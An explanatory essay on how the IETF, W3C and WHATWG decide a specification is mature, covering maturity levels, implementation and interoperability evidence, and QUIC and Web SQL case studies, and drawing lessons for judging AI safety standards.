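# How Standards Bodies Judge That a Specification Is Ready, and What This Shows About AI Safety Standards

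## What does it mean to call a specification mature?

A specification is a precise technical text that engineers follow when they build, test or run something. It may set the order in which two computers exchange messages, the thickness of a cable's insulation, or the way a laboratory prepares a sample before measuring it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the rules that Internet engineers work under, applies the term to any description of a "protocol, service, procedure, convention, or format", where a protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange data. Anyone can write a specification, and a company may keep one private for use in its own factories.

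Under the usual definition, which the Croatian standards institute prints in HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a standard is a document established by consensus, approved by a recognised body and meant "for common and repeated use". The wording goes back to Guide 2, a general vocabulary of standardisation whose current edition is ISO (2004). A note advises that standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, but the definition does not require evidence that the specification works. A document can therefore be a standard before anyone has built or tried what it describes, as long as the right people agreed on it. European Union law adds to the definition that compliance is not compulsory, though a regulation can make a standard binding by referring to it.

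A standards body is an organisation that writes and approves standards. Five matter most for the Internet and for AI:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of volunteers who write the Internet's protocols and who, as Alvestrand (2004), in *A Mission Statement for the IETF*, describes them, take part as individuals and not as delegates of companies or governments.
- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is a non-profit organisation, founder Tim Berners-Lee, in which more than 330 member organisations, a staff of about fifty and the public develop web standards by consensus, according to W3C's *Who we are*.
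- The WHATWG is a community that has maintained constantly revised "Living Standards" for the web since 2004, with a steering group from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that, under the terms of WHATWG's *Further working mode changes*, resolves disputes.
- ISO/IEC is the joint label of two global bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission; ISO works through experts whom its national members nominate.
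- CEN and CENELEC are two associations that the European Union recognises as writers of European standards, and CEN and CENELEC's *European Standardization* puts the share that they write at the request of the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association at around 30%.

An implementation is a working version of a specification, such as a browser, a router or an electric plug. It conforms if it meets the requirements in the text. Implementations interoperate if separate teams built them and they work together correctly. Conformance and interoperability often occur together, but neither guarantees the other. Two programs that depart from the text in the same way may still work together, while two that follow it exactly can fail to connect because the text leaves an option open, which Salz and Bradner expressly allow.

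Fields differ in how much they check conformance. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on workshops about AI standards, explains that ISO and the IEC call such checking conformity assessment. They define it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and it includes testing, inspection, audit and certification. Internet bodies do very little of it. *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators* (Nottingham, 2023) notes that the IETF and the W3C run no formal conformance tests and do not attempt certification. Alvestrand says that the IETF neither mandates nor polices the use of its standards.

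### Four claims behind one word

Many standards bodies give a specification a label to show how far along it is. The IETF calls its labels "maturity levels". In Salz and Bradner's general description, a specification at the highest level is stable, has independent implementations that interoperate, enjoys public support and is recognisably useful, wording that the IETF has kept since 1996. Somebody who hears that a specification is "mature" could take the word in any of four ways:

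- Clarity: the text is clear enough that strangers who follow it build the same thing.
- Use: people really use it.
- Acceptance: the people concerned agree to it.
- Purpose: it achieves what it is for.

A specification can be clear, widely used and accepted, and still describe an unsafe product. Suppose a drawing fixes the length and spacing of the pins on a household plug and the depth of the holes in its socket. A factory in one country makes plugs from the drawing and a factory in another makes sockets. The two firms never speak, yet every plug fits every socket, which is good evidence that the drawing is clear. Over the next ten years builders put the socket into most new houses, so the design is in use. Manufacturers, electricians and officials have argued over the drawing, dealt with the objections and settled on it, so it has acceptance. But the design is unsafe, because a child who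 pulls a plug halfway out of the wall can touch a live pin.

The plug that gave the shock fit its socket and conformed to the drawing, which had no rule about covering the pins. The design succeeds if its only purpose was to bring current to a lamp, but fails if it was also meant to keep people away from the current. Fitting more plugs into more sockets would not have revealed this fault. Wide use has made matters worse, because the hazard is now in most new houses and their owners have strong reasons not to rewire.

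A protocol can also be widely used without being clearly specified. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) used eight case studies to examine why some Internet technologies spread and others did not. At the start, it mattered most that a protocol met a real need and benefited early adopters before everyone else had joined, while good technical design and security hardly mattered. Network address translation, which lets many devices share one Internet address, spread although its behaviour was underspecified and therefore unpredictable. Thaler and Aboba chose the cases to illustrate their points, so the collection cannot show how often protocols spread without clear specifications.

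It is easy to go from saying that a protocol is widely used to saying that it met its goals, and Thaler and Aboba do this themselves. They define a successful protocol as one that "both meets its original goals and is widely deployed". Yet they call Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), an early method of protecting Wi-Fi traffic, a success because it was easy to introduce and had value when there was no alternative, even though they record that it misused its cipher and did not sufficiently mitigate the threats against it. Some protection may well have been better than none, but it is a guess that this was all WEP was meant to provide, and their evidence is only about its use.

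A standards body may also accept a specification that few people go on to use, or one that is already popular. Nottingham (2024) points out in *There Are No Standards Police* that for every standard like the web's HTTP, there are hundreds of documents from the IETF, the W3C and others that never caught on, because hardly anyone was interested beyond the participants who had agreed on them. HTTP itself took off outside the IETF, which standardised and refined it afterwards.

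Nottingham draws a more hopeful lesson from this. He argues that because nobody has to adopt an Internet standard, voluntary adoption is a "proving function", so the committee has less to judge. This largely holds when users can notice a failure. Buyers will return a plug that does not fit, but one that shocks one household in a hundred thousand each year will keep selling because its buyers cannot tell that they chose badly. Thaler and Aboba add that adoption is especially poor at revealing security faults, because attackers often take an interest in a protocol only once enough people use it to make it a worthwhile target. In those cases, the evidence of harm appears some years after adoption.

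Showing that a standard achieves its purpose takes a different sort of evidence. A standard meant to reduce harm is effective if following it lowers that harm compared with not following it. To judge the plug, somebody would have to count shocks in houses that have it and in similar houses that have another design, or at least test whether a finger can reach a live pin and have separate evidence that people get hurt this way. Conformance is no substitute for such a comparison. Narayanan and colleagues describe the workshop case of LEED, a standard for environmentally sustainable buildings whose criteria range from water usage to bicycle parking. An inspector can check that a building has a bicycle rack, but that doesn't show whether anyone drives less because of it. The same report recommends that the US standards institute NIST support testbeds to monitor whether AI standards are effective,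 which suggests that publication or adoption doesn't settle the question.

### What a standard can specify

The plug example concerns parts that fit together, but standards also cover things that don't have to fit anything. The British AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* sorts standards by purpose. Apart from those that only define vocabulary, there are four kinds, and "implementation" means something different for each.

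HZN's *Types of standards* defines an interface standard by the "compatibility of products or systems at their points of interconnection". A standard for the spacing of a plug's pins is an example, and so is almost everything the IETF and the W3C write. An implementation is one side of the connection, such as a plug or a browser, and the obvious way to check it is to connect it to something another team built.

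A measurement standard defines a unit or a test method. For the plug, it might specify how to measure the current that leaks to the outer casing, including which instrument to use, at what humidity, and on how many samples. Here an implementation is a laboratory carrying out the procedure. Two laboratories can test the same plug and compare their figures, and close agreement (reproducibility) is the nearest thing a measurement has to interoperability. Reproducibility doesn't establish validity, because laboratories can agree closely on a figure that doesn't predict shocks.

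A standard for a product sets a level that the product itself must reach. For example, it may require that no finger can touch a live pin, or that a medical device be accurate to a given threshold before a hospital uses it. Under HZN's definition, such a standard exists to establish a product's "fitness for purpose", so it considers purpose from the start. The implementation is the product, and an inspector can examine one specimen without a second team having to build another. The inspection shows whether the product reaches the level, but whether the level is right depends on what the people who chose it knew at the time.

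The last kind, the management-system standard, sets requirements for an organisation rather than its goods. The plug maker would have to name somebody responsible for safety, assess risks on a schedule, log complaints and have a procedure for recalling a bad batch. An implementation is a firm that works this way, including its staff, habits and records. To claim conformance, the firm needs evidence that it meets the requirements. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that this evidence generally comes from an audit by the firm's own staff or by outsiders, and that an audit by an independent third party can lead to a certificate. ISO's list of standards to which a firm can claim conformance includes one for managing artificial intelligence. Two certified firms may have quite different procedures, and it is hard to say what it would mean for them to interoperate.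 A certificate for the firm also does not show whether a given plug has covered pins.

A standard of any of the four kinds can be a safety standard. *Types of standards*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists the safety standard as a separate type beside interface, testing and product standards, but defines it by its aim, the safety of people and the environment. A rule on covered pins, a leakage test and a recall procedure can all be safety standards. The document's form determines what an implementation is and how somebody might check it, while its aim determines what would count as success.

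For most interface standards, the evidence that Internet bodies collect about clarity, use and acceptance is also reasonably good evidence that the standard serves its purpose. Alvestrand places the benefit of a standard to the Internet in interoperability, the ability of many products to work together and deliver something useful to users. Engineers who have connected several independent products and seen them work have therefore observed much of what the standard was for. But Alvestrand's definition of quality requires more than a text that all builders understand in the same way. It also includes the expectation that using the standard will be effective and will not harm the Internet. Builders can demonstrate their common understanding by building, but they mostly have to judge in advance whether the standard will cause harm.

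A safety standard lacks this overlap. AI developers could all interpret its text the same way, follow it and approve of it, and people might still be harmed as often as before. Such a standard has to be judged by whether it achieves its purpose, and the evidence that Internet standards bodies gather shows this only indirectly. How much that evidence can help in judging an AI safety standard, and what other evidence is needed, depends first on how those bodies gather it and what they take it to prove.

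## How do the IETF, the W3C and browser makers decide that a specification is ready?

The IETF, the W3C and the WHATWG all want to see working software before they fully trust a specification, but at different stages. The IETF normally publishes first and looks for implementations later, if at all. The W3C withholds its final label until implementations exist. The WHATWG never finishes a document, so it judges each change separately and can accept one once browser makers support it and somebody has written tests.

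### The IETF: from draft to Proposed Standard

Suppose an engineer has found a way for mail servers to compress the messages they exchange. She starts by posting an Internet-Draft, a working document with no formal status that anyone may submit. The IETF marks a draft as expired if nobody changes it for six months, although Carpenter (2026), in *Some Anachronisms in IETF Standards Process Documents*, calls the expiry meaningless because the public archive keeps every draft.

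Most drafts go no further. According to the IETF (2026) activity report, people posted 733 new drafts between 1 November 2025 and 14 March 2026, and the IETF's leadership put 74 documents out for final comment in the same period. A draft can take years to reach final comment, so the 74 documents are not a subset of the 733, but the figures give an idea of the proportion that get that far.

If the compression idea attracts enough interest, a working group adopts the draft. A working group is a set of volunteers chartered to work on a particular topic, mostly on a public mailing list. Adoption makes the draft the basis for further work without committing the group to publish it. Revision can take many rounds. A draft about verifying the routes that Internet traffic takes was at version 31 when the IETF announced its final comment period on 17 November 2026. When the text seems finished, the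 group's chairs hold a working group last call, a final request for objections within the group. The group then sends the document to its Area Director, a manager who oversees a family of related working groups.

The decision then passes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the Area Directors and the IETF chair. It opens a second last call for comments, this time from the whole IETF and anyone else. According to Salz and Bradner, this lasts at least two weeks for a working group's document and four weeks for one submitted by an individual. The IESG then considers whether the document meets the criteria for its level, and whether its technical quality and clarity are as expected at that level. It may commission an independent review, and any Area Director can hold the document up with an objection that the working group has to resolve. Salz and Bradner say that the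 criteria are reasonably objective but offer "no algorithmic guarantee" of approval, and that the IESG's experienced collective judgement is essential.

The draft rules also forbid the IETF to publish a document without consensus, but they did not specify who decides whether there is consensus. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, the working group in charge of the rules agreed in July 2026 that everyone understands this to be the IESG's job and that the editors should write it down.

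If the IESG approves, the IETF publishes the text as an RFC (for "Request for Comments"), a numbered document that never changes. Engineers can report errors, which the RFC Editor lists separately, or write a new RFC that replaces the old one. The usual label at this point is Proposed Standard, which requires a specification to be stable, with its known design choices resolved and no known technical omissions. It must also have had significant review and appear to have "enough community interest to be considered valuable".

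A specification usually does not need an implementation to become a Proposed Standard. Salz and Bradner call implementation and operational experience highly desirable, and the IESG may require it for a specification that affects the core Internet protocols or could disrupt the network. Without such a requirement, the mail compression scheme can become a Proposed Standard before any server has used it.

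The meaning of "Proposed Standard" has changed. In RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rules, Bradner advised implementers to treat Proposed Standards as immature specifications. By 2014 this advice was so far from practice that Kolkman, Bradner and Turner wrote RFC 7127 to correct it, and the IETF now describes Proposed Standards as good enough to deploy on the Internet. Much of the Internet runs on them, including TLS 1.3, which the IETF published as a Proposed Standard in 2018 and which encrypts a large part of all web traffic.

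### The criteria for an Internet Standard

A specification has to spend at least six months as a Proposed Standard before it can move up to Internet Standard, the higher of the two levels. Somebody then has to ask for the promotion and explain how the specification meets four criteria:

- At least two independent implementations interoperate, and they have widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
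- The list of reported errors contains none that would make a new implementation fail to work with those already in use.
- The specification has no unused features that greatly increase the complexity of implementing it.
- If implementers need patented or otherwise controlled technology, the implementations show at least two independent, separate and successful uses of the licensing process.

The IESG reviews the reported errors and holds a last call of at least four weeks. If there is consensus, the specification gets a number in a series reserved for Internet Standards.

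"Independent" means that the implementations come from different code bases, so two companies that ship the same open-source library count once. The rule on errors protects newcomers who have only the text to go by. The rule on unused features removes parts that nobody has tried in practice but every new team would have to build. A patent holder could license one friendly firm and refuse the rest, so the patent rule requires two separate licences, which are some evidence that other firms can get one too.

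All four criteria concern the specification's clarity and use, or whether outsiders are free to implement it. Purpose appears in the IETF's rules only in the general description of an Internet Standard, where Salz and Bradner refer to a "generally held belief" that the protocol or service provides significant benefit to the Internet community. Whoever requests the promotion must explain how the specification meets the four criteria, but need not present evidence for this belief.

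The six-month minimum rarely matters, because most specifications never move from Proposed Standard to Internet Standard, and those that do can take much longer. IPv6, the current version of the protocol that gives every device on the Internet an address, became a Proposed Standard in 1995 and an Internet Standard in 2017. Between 5 and 18 November 2026, the IETF announced eight last calls and four approvals for its standards track, and all twelve were for Proposed Standard. Two weeks is a small sample, but it fits what IETF participants have said about their process for more than twenty years.

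### Labels outside the standards track

Some RFCs are not on the standards track. The IETF labels a specification Experimental if it is part of a research or development effort, and advises that generally only people taking part in the experiment should use it. An Experimental specification can later move onto the standards track. For example, LISP is a routing protocol that separates a device's identity from its location. In 2013 the IETF published an Experimental method for sending one message to many receivers over LISP, and on 5 November 2026 it approved a revised version as a Proposed Standard.

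Informational documents carry no recommendation. The IESG can label a specification Historic if a newer one has replaced it or it has become obsolete for another reason. A working group, an Area Director or another interested party can request the label, and the IESG decides after a last call. The label applies only to the document, and people can keep using the protocol.

A Best Current Practice is an IETF document that sets out how network operators should run their systems or how the IETF itself should work. It is the IETF's closest equivalent to a management-system standard. It goes through much the same review as a Proposed Standard but has no higher level to reach. Salz and Bradner explain that such documents do not suit a phased introduction and generally make sense only if people adopt them fully and at once. The process therefore ends when the IESG approves the document, and nobody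 has to show later that the practice worked.

### How three levels became two

The 1996 rules included a level in between, called Draft Standard. To reach it, a working group had to submit a report documenting interoperability between at least two implementations from different code bases, and remove any feature not shown to work in two implementations. The group therefore had to show that separate teams could build the same thing from the text before it had to show, for full Standard, that the specification was widely used.

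In *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, Housley, Crocker and Burger (2011) wrote that the vast majority of IETF standards-track specifications never got beyond Proposed Standard, and that very few had advanced in the previous ten years. The implementation reports required for advancement had also varied widely in form and detail, so Dusseault and Sparks published guidance on writing them in 2009, as RFC 5657. Two years later Housley and colleagues merged the upper two levels and stopped requiring the reports. They argued that testing for interoperability remained important, but that deployment and use were enough to show that specifications interoperated.

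This is a reasonable argument about products but a weaker one about the text of a specification. Ten mail servers may work together in the field because their makers tested them against each other and copied each other's behaviour, and an eleventh team with only the RFC could still fail. The rule on reported errors covers part of this problem, but only if somebody has noticed and reported the fault.

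Housley and colleagues also removed a yearly review of documents that had not reached the top level. Nobody had been carrying it out, and they reported no ill effects on the process from its absence. That is weak evidence, because the review was when someone would have checked how those documents were doing.

Participants had proposed the change to a two-level track several times since 2003, but the IESG showed little interest in the mid-2000s. The IESG's notice of approval, *Protocol Action*, describes years of controversial discussion and a compromise that makes a small change without a major overhaul. The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2011), in *RFC 6410 : Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels*, called the old scheme a sacred cow and wondered whether the debate had ended only for the time being.

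Some participants, most clearly Carpenter, think the reform did not go far enough. He argues that the IETF now reviews Proposed Standards more strictly than the 1996 text requires and that promotion to Internet Standard follows a very similar procedure, so the two levels no longer differ in practice. He would keep one level and call it Internet Standard. Authors would have to include a section on the status of known implementations, which is optional today, and the IESG would treat the four current criteria as questions to consider where they apply. He was still revising the proposal in September 2026.

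Carpenter is probably right that the Internet Standard label shows little about how carefully people have reviewed a text. But it does show that somebody has checked for two interoperating implementations in wide use, which the Proposed Standard label does not. With a single level, a specification that nobody had built could be called an Internet Standard, and outsiders would have to read the record behind each one to find out whether it had been implemented.

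### The rewrite of the rules

The IETF is now rewriting RFC 2026, in a draft that participants call 2026bis. The current rules described above come from this draft, by Salz and Bradner. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026) dates the effort to August 2024 and says it aims to make the foundational documents match reality. The IETF chartered a working group to merge more than twenty RFCs that have amended the 1996 rules and a companion document on working groups. The group may change the substance only on a couple of listed points, so the four criteria and the two levels stay as they are.

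The group missed its June 2026 date for sending the new text to the IESG. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page shows that the eleventh numbered draft, dated 1 July, was in working group last call that month. At the IETF's July meeting, Salz and Bradner (2026) listed the remaining steps in *2026bis update*: a twelfth draft, another working group last call and a review by the Area Director. The index of the group's mailing list shows no new version up to 17 September, and the IETF's announcements from 5 to 18 November contain no last call for it. In early December 2026 the rewrite had almost certainly not taken effect, so RFC 2026 and its amendments were still in force.

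The delay gives a fair picture of what a last call examines. Readers carefully checked the wording and the group's authority to change it. In June the cryptographer Bernstein (2026) objected on the mailing list to two added words. The old rules required open review and discussion of disagreements, but the new text required open discussion only "where appropriate". He argued that this was a change of policy, not just a merger, so the charter did not allow it. Another participant disagreed, but the editors removed this and similar additions. In July the group decided to reverse some of the removals, because the 1996 rules had never required every discussion to be public.

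### The W3C: implementations before the final label

At the W3C, work begins when members approve a charter for a working group. The group publishes a Working Draft and revises it in public, while other W3C groups review it for accessibility, internationalisation, privacy and security. The W3C does not promise that these drafts will be stable.

When the group believes that the technical work is finished, it asks to publish a Candidate Recommendation. W3C's *HTML5.3*, a plan for a version of the language in which people write web pages, sets out what this involved. The group had to show that it had met its own requirements and that the document had received wide review, and explain how it proposed to demonstrate implementation. A comment period of at least four weeks followed. Publication invites browser makers and others to implement the text, and the group revises it in response to what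 they find.

To reach the last stage, Recommendation, the group needs what the W3C calls adequate implementation experience. The W3C's general rules, its Process Document, set no number. They say that the specification must be clear, complete and relevant enough to market needs to ensure that independent interoperable implementations of each feature "will be realized". Read literally, this is a forecast, and the W3C's staff judge it with the help of six questions:

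- Has somebody implemented each feature, and how has the group demonstrated this?
- Are there independent interoperable implementations of the current text?
- Have people other than the specification's authors implemented it?
- Have implementers deployed their versions publicly?
- Is there experience at every level of the specification's ecosystem, for example among those who write content as well as those who make browsers?
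- Have implementers reported difficulties or problems?

The question about other people's implementations helps because an author who implements her own specification can fill gaps in the text from memory, which a count of implementations would not reveal. The question about difficulties prompts people to report problems that a list of successes would omit.

Working groups often set their own minimum number of implementations. The HTML5.3 group accepted a substantive addition only if at least two independent shipping products had implemented it interoperably, and it promised to remove features that fell short. Products counted as independent only if different parties had developed them and they did not share code for the feature. The W3C had earlier abandoned Web SQL, a proposed database for browsers, because every implementer had used the same underlying software. A "shipping" product had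 to be available to the general public and meant for general use, though a beta version or nightly build qualified if its makers called it stable enough.

The same plan described HTML as extremely widely implemented, and treated implementation and the use that comes with it as generally sufficient review. Use does reveal many faults, but people who use a web page are not reviewing the specification behind it, and most of them could not say whether a fault comes from the page, the browser or the specification. The plan had no lasting effect, because the W3C and the WHATWG agreed in 2019 to work together on the WHATWG's version of HTML, and HTML5.3 never became a Recommendation.

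Until 18 August 2025, a specification passed through another stage, Proposed Recommendation, between Candidate Recommendation and Recommendation. It entered this stage once the group had shown implementation experience, and the W3C's member organisations then reviewed it. W3C (2025) announced a new Process Document that removes the stage and applies the members' review directly to the Candidate Recommendation. The W3C says that the change cuts administrative steps and maintains the qualifications for a Recommendation. Like the IETF in 2011, the W3C removed a middle level, but it kept that level's demand for evidence.

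A group can also amend a published Recommendation without taking the whole document through the track again. Approval is automatic if nobody has formally objected and the group has settled the issues that people raised. Because no staff member weighs the evidence in that case, the rule is more exact. Two different implementers must have put the change into at least two distinct products, and the group must show this with passing results from a test suite that covers the change extensively, unless its charter sets another requirement.

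### The WHATWG: one change at a time

The WHATWG gives its Living Standards no maturity levels. What it has to decide is whether a particular change is ready to go in.

A change usually starts as an idea on the standard's public issue tracker. The proposer works out the details there with the editors, finds out whether browser makers are interested, and submits the exact change to the text. The editors can accept it only if at least two implementers support it, no other implementer strongly objects, and there are tests that check whether a browser behaves as the new text requires. The three remaining major browser engines are Google's, which Microsoft's browser also uses, Apple's and Mozilla's. Two implementers are therefore a majority, and a strong objection from one company can stop a change that the other two want.

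Support means that an implementer wants the feature, even if it has not shipped anything yet. The WHATWG therefore requires less implementation than the W3C does before a Recommendation. It can do this because its editors can correct or remove a passage at any time, whereas an RFC or an older Recommendation stays as published. The proposer also files a bug report with each browser maker so that the change gets onto its list of work.

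Large features sometimes got lost in this informal procedure, and newcomers found it hard to get a clear answer from implementers. The WHATWG therefore added an optional sequence of stages. According to WHATWG (2025), a feature at stage 0 is only a description of a problem, and a feature at stage 4 is fully part of the standard. Each stage in between requires more agreement from the community, including implementers and the standard's editors. After more than a year, one proposal had reached stage 4, one was at stage 3 and six were at stages 1 and 2. Many other changes had meanwhile been added through the ordinary procedure.

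The WHATWG took the idea of numbered stages from TC39, the committee that defines the JavaScript programming language, but the WHATWG's stage 4 comes earlier in a feature's development. TC39 requires two compatible implementations that pass its acceptance tests before a feature reaches stage 4. The WHATWG requires only that the feature be in the specification's text and that some implementers want it.

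### What the evidence looks like

At the IETF, the evidence that a specification is ready is mostly prose. A request for promotion to Internet Standard includes a written explanation, in no set form, of how the specification meets the criteria. A draft may also include an Implementation Status section, which RFC 7942 (Sheffer and Farrel, 2016) describes. This section lists the known implementations so that reviewers can take running code into account. The editors remove it before publication because it would soon be out of date, so readers of the finished RFC cannot tell from it whether anybody had built the protocol.

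For the web, most of the evidence comes from web-platform-tests, a public collection of tests that browser makers share. A typical test is a small web page with a script. The proposal that reached the WHATWG's stage 4 is a command called moveBefore(), which moves part of a page without resetting it. A test for it can put a second page in a frame, move the frame, and check that the inner page has not reloaded. The same file runs in every browser, and each browser passes or fails. Scripts cannot easily judge appearance, so to test layout, the tester writes two pages that use different code but should look identical, and a program compares screenshots of them.

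Engineers at the browser companies write many of these tests while they build a feature. They copy their tests into the shared collection and import tests from it that others wrote. A public website shows the results for the main browsers side by side. Since 2022 the companies have also run a yearly project, Interop, in which they agree on a list of troublesome features and publish each browser's score on the tests for those features.

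A W3C implementation report is often an extract from such test results, with a row for each test and a column for each browser. The working group looks for tests that fewer than two browsers pass, counting browsers built on the same engine as one. It then has to repair, remove or explain the features those tests cover.

The two-implementation rule applies to each feature separately, and the HTML5.3 plan states that no single product has to implement everything. For example, a specification with ten features would pass if one browser supported features 1 to 7, another supported 4 to 10, and a third supported 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, because each feature would have two implementations. But no browser would support all ten, so a web page that relied on all of them would not work anywhere. Web developers therefore still have to find out which features they can safely combine, even when the implementation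 report is complete and correct.

The table compares the three bodies on the points where their rules differ most.

| | IETF | W3C | WHATWG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Internet-Draft, working group, IETF last call, IESG approval, Proposed Standard, Internet Standard | Working Draft, Candidate Recommendation, Recommendation | Issue, proposed change, acceptance into the Living Standard; optional stages 0 to 4 |
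| What the body judges | A whole document | A whole document, and later amendments to it | A single change |
| Who decides | The IESG | W3C staff and member organisations | The editors, with browser makers; a steering group resolves disputes |
| Implementations needed | Usually none for Proposed Standard; two independent, interoperating and widely deployed for Internet Standard | Adequate experience, which staff judge by six questions; two products by two implementers for streamlined amendments | None shipped; support from two implementers and no strong objection |
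| Usual form of the evidence | A written explanation; an optional status section in drafts | An implementation report, often from shared tests | Statements of support, shared tests, bug reports to browser makers |
| Minimum time | Two-week last call for a working group's draft; then six months and a four-week last call for Internet Standard | Four weeks of comment on a Candidate Recommendation | None fixed |
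| Where purpose comes in | A generally held belief in significant benefit | Relevance to market needs | Browser makers' interest in the feature |

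## What do independent implementations and interoperability tests prove?

The IETF asks for two independent implementations before it promotes a specification to Internet Standard, and many W3C working groups set themselves a similar minimum. They do this because authors know what they meant, which makes them poor judges of whether their own text is clear.

Suppose a specification for compressing mail requires every message to begin with its length. One team writes a program that sends the length after compression, as the author intended. A second team's program sends the length before compression. When the second program compresses a message from 9,000 bytes to 3,000, it still sends 9,000 as the length. The first program receives 3,000 bytes, waits for the other 6,000 and eventually times out. Neither team could have found this problem alone, because each program works with a copy of itself.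 When the engineers compare what they sent and reread the specification, they see that both readings were reasonable. The working group adds the words "after compression", which removes the ambiguity for a third team.

Omissions show up in the same way. If the specification has no rule for an empty message, one team may send a length of zero and another may send nothing.

A failure like this is direct evidence that the text needs work. A pass is weaker evidence, because its value depends on whether the teams could have disagreed and whether the tests gave them a chance to.

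### Reading a grid of results

When there are more than two products, engineers usually test every sender with every receiver and record the results in a grid. The grid below is an invented example for the mail scheme, with four teams called North, South, East and West. Each row is a sender and each column is a receiver. O means the connection opened, M means the message arrived intact, and E means the connection ended cleanly.

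| Sender ↓ Receiver → | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | O M E | O M E | O E | O E |
| South | O M E | O M E | O E | O E |
| East | O E | O E | O M E | O M E |
| West | O | O | O M | O M |

West's row has no E, even where West sends to itself. All the other senders end their connections cleanly with every receiver, so the fault is almost certainly in West's sending code.

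The missing Ms form a different pattern. North and South can exchange messages with each other, and so can East and West, but no message gets through between the two pairs. When products split into groups like this, the most likely cause is a sentence in the specification that can be read two ways. If only West had read the sentence differently, the Ms would have been missing only where West was paired with another product, and the engineers might have taken the problem for an ordinary bug. They have to check the specification to tell whether the cause is an ambiguous sentence or a bug.

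The IETF used a grid of this kind in November 2017 at a hackathon for QUIC, a protocol for fast, encrypted connections that is now a basic part of the web. The results sheet lists eleven implementations as clients down the side and as servers across the top. Letters show whether each pair had completed the opening handshake, exchanged data and closed the connection. Some pairs had all three letters, others had only the first, and one client's row was empty. Empty cells are hard to interpret because those pairs may simply not have been tested.

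Regular interoperability tests improved the QUIC specification. According to *Observing the Evolution of QUIC Implementations* (2018), more than a dozen teams were building QUIC while the working group was still drafting it, and the tests helped to identify ambiguities in the text.

The work of testing by hand increases quickly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of products. IETF's *Automating interoperability testing to improve open standards for the Internet* (2020) introduced a tool that runs the tests automatically over simulated networks. The tool started with thirteen implementations, two of them only servers and one only a client. That makes 122 pairings of different products, and each must go through every test. The tool's public results page, QUIC Interop Runner, now updates several times a day.

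### The chance of exposing an unclear clause

A simple model shows how much the number of teams matters. Suppose a clause has two possible readings, and each of *n* teams independently chooses the more natural one with probability *p*. The test exposes the ambiguity unless all the teams choose the same reading. They all choose the natural reading with probability *p*ⁿ and the other with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of exposing the ambiguity is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

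| Number of teams | Chance of exposure if *p* = 0.7 | Chance of exposure if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

With two teams and *p* = 0.7, the chance that both read the clause the same way is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so more than half of such clauses go undetected. If a specification has ten of them, two teams will expose about four. Even ten teams will miss a clause that 95% of readers take the same way more often than not. Such a clause does less damage, but the twentieth or thirtieth team to build from the text may still misread it.

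These figures assume that the tests cover the clause. If they cover only half the clauses, the chance for two teams falls from 0.42 to 0.21.

Independence matters even more than the number of products. If five products all use the same open-source library to handle the clause, they share one reading of it, so the chance of exposing the ambiguity is zero. If three of the five share a library and the other two teams wrote their own code, there are three independent readings, and the chance is 0.63, compared with 0.83 for five independent products. Teams can also share a reading without sharing code, for instance if they learned the subject from the same tutorial or asked the same colleague what the sentence meant. If two teams' readings have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that they disagree is again 0.21.

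The chance is also zero for a flaw in the design. Suppose the specification clearly requires a server to unpack every compressed message, with no limit on the unpacked size. An attacker could then send a tiny message that expands until it fills the server's disk. All the teams understand the rule and implement it the same way, so every cell in the grid is a pass. Teams that follow the text more faithfully are more likely to share the weakness.

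Testing together can also hide an ambiguity in the specification, even after it has been found. Two engineers at a hackathon might get their programs to connect by changing one of them, without anyone changing the specification.

### An ambiguity that survived the tests

When the IETF published the QUIC specification in May 2021, it still contained an important ambiguity, despite unusually thorough interoperability testing. *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations* (Ang, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to find it. A program sends a server valid and invalid messages in many orders and with different delays, and builds a model of how the server responds. The researchers produced 186 models from 19 implementations under different security settings, compared them in pairs and investigated each difference. They found 55 implementation errors.

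It also exposed a gap in the text. Under the specification, a client's first packet always contains the start of the cryptographic handshake, but no explicit rule covers what a server must do if the packet arrives without it. A few servers dropped the packet or refused the connection. Many opened a connection and set aside memory for it, and Microsoft's server answered without opening one. Ang and colleagues then had 50,000 clients send each server a single such packet. Memory use rose from about 500 megabytes to 3 gigabytes at ten of the 19 servers, and one server crashed. An attacker could therefore have used the gap to put servers out of action.

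The teams had read the text differently, as the argument for independent implementations would lead us to expect. But a client that follows the specification never sends such a packet, so ordinary tests between compliant products would not have revealed the difference.

Researchers have therefore also tested QUIC products against a program that acts as the other end of the connection. They write part of the specification as a formal model, which the program uses to generate messages that the rules allow but existing products may never send. *It Takes a Village* (2025) reports that these randomised tests reach corner cases that interoperability testing rarely reveals, and can detect many security flaws. Crochet, Rousseaux and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy*, applied the method to seven implementations of a late draft, found ambiguities in the text and suggested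 corrections.

Ang and colleagues warn that their comparison of 19 implementations would miss any logical flaw that all 19 shared. They consider such a flaw highly unlikely for QUIC, whose implementers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba as well as individual developers. For another web technology, however, every implementation contained the same engine.

### Web SQL

Web SQL let a web page keep a database in the user's browser and query it in SQL, the usual language for databases. Versions of Safari, Chrome and Opera supported it, and all of them used SQLite, a free database engine that anyone can include in a product. The W3C stopped work on the specification in November 2010. W3C's *Web SQL Database* (2010) says the work had reached an impasse because the group needed several independent implementations to continue, and everyone interested had used SQLite.

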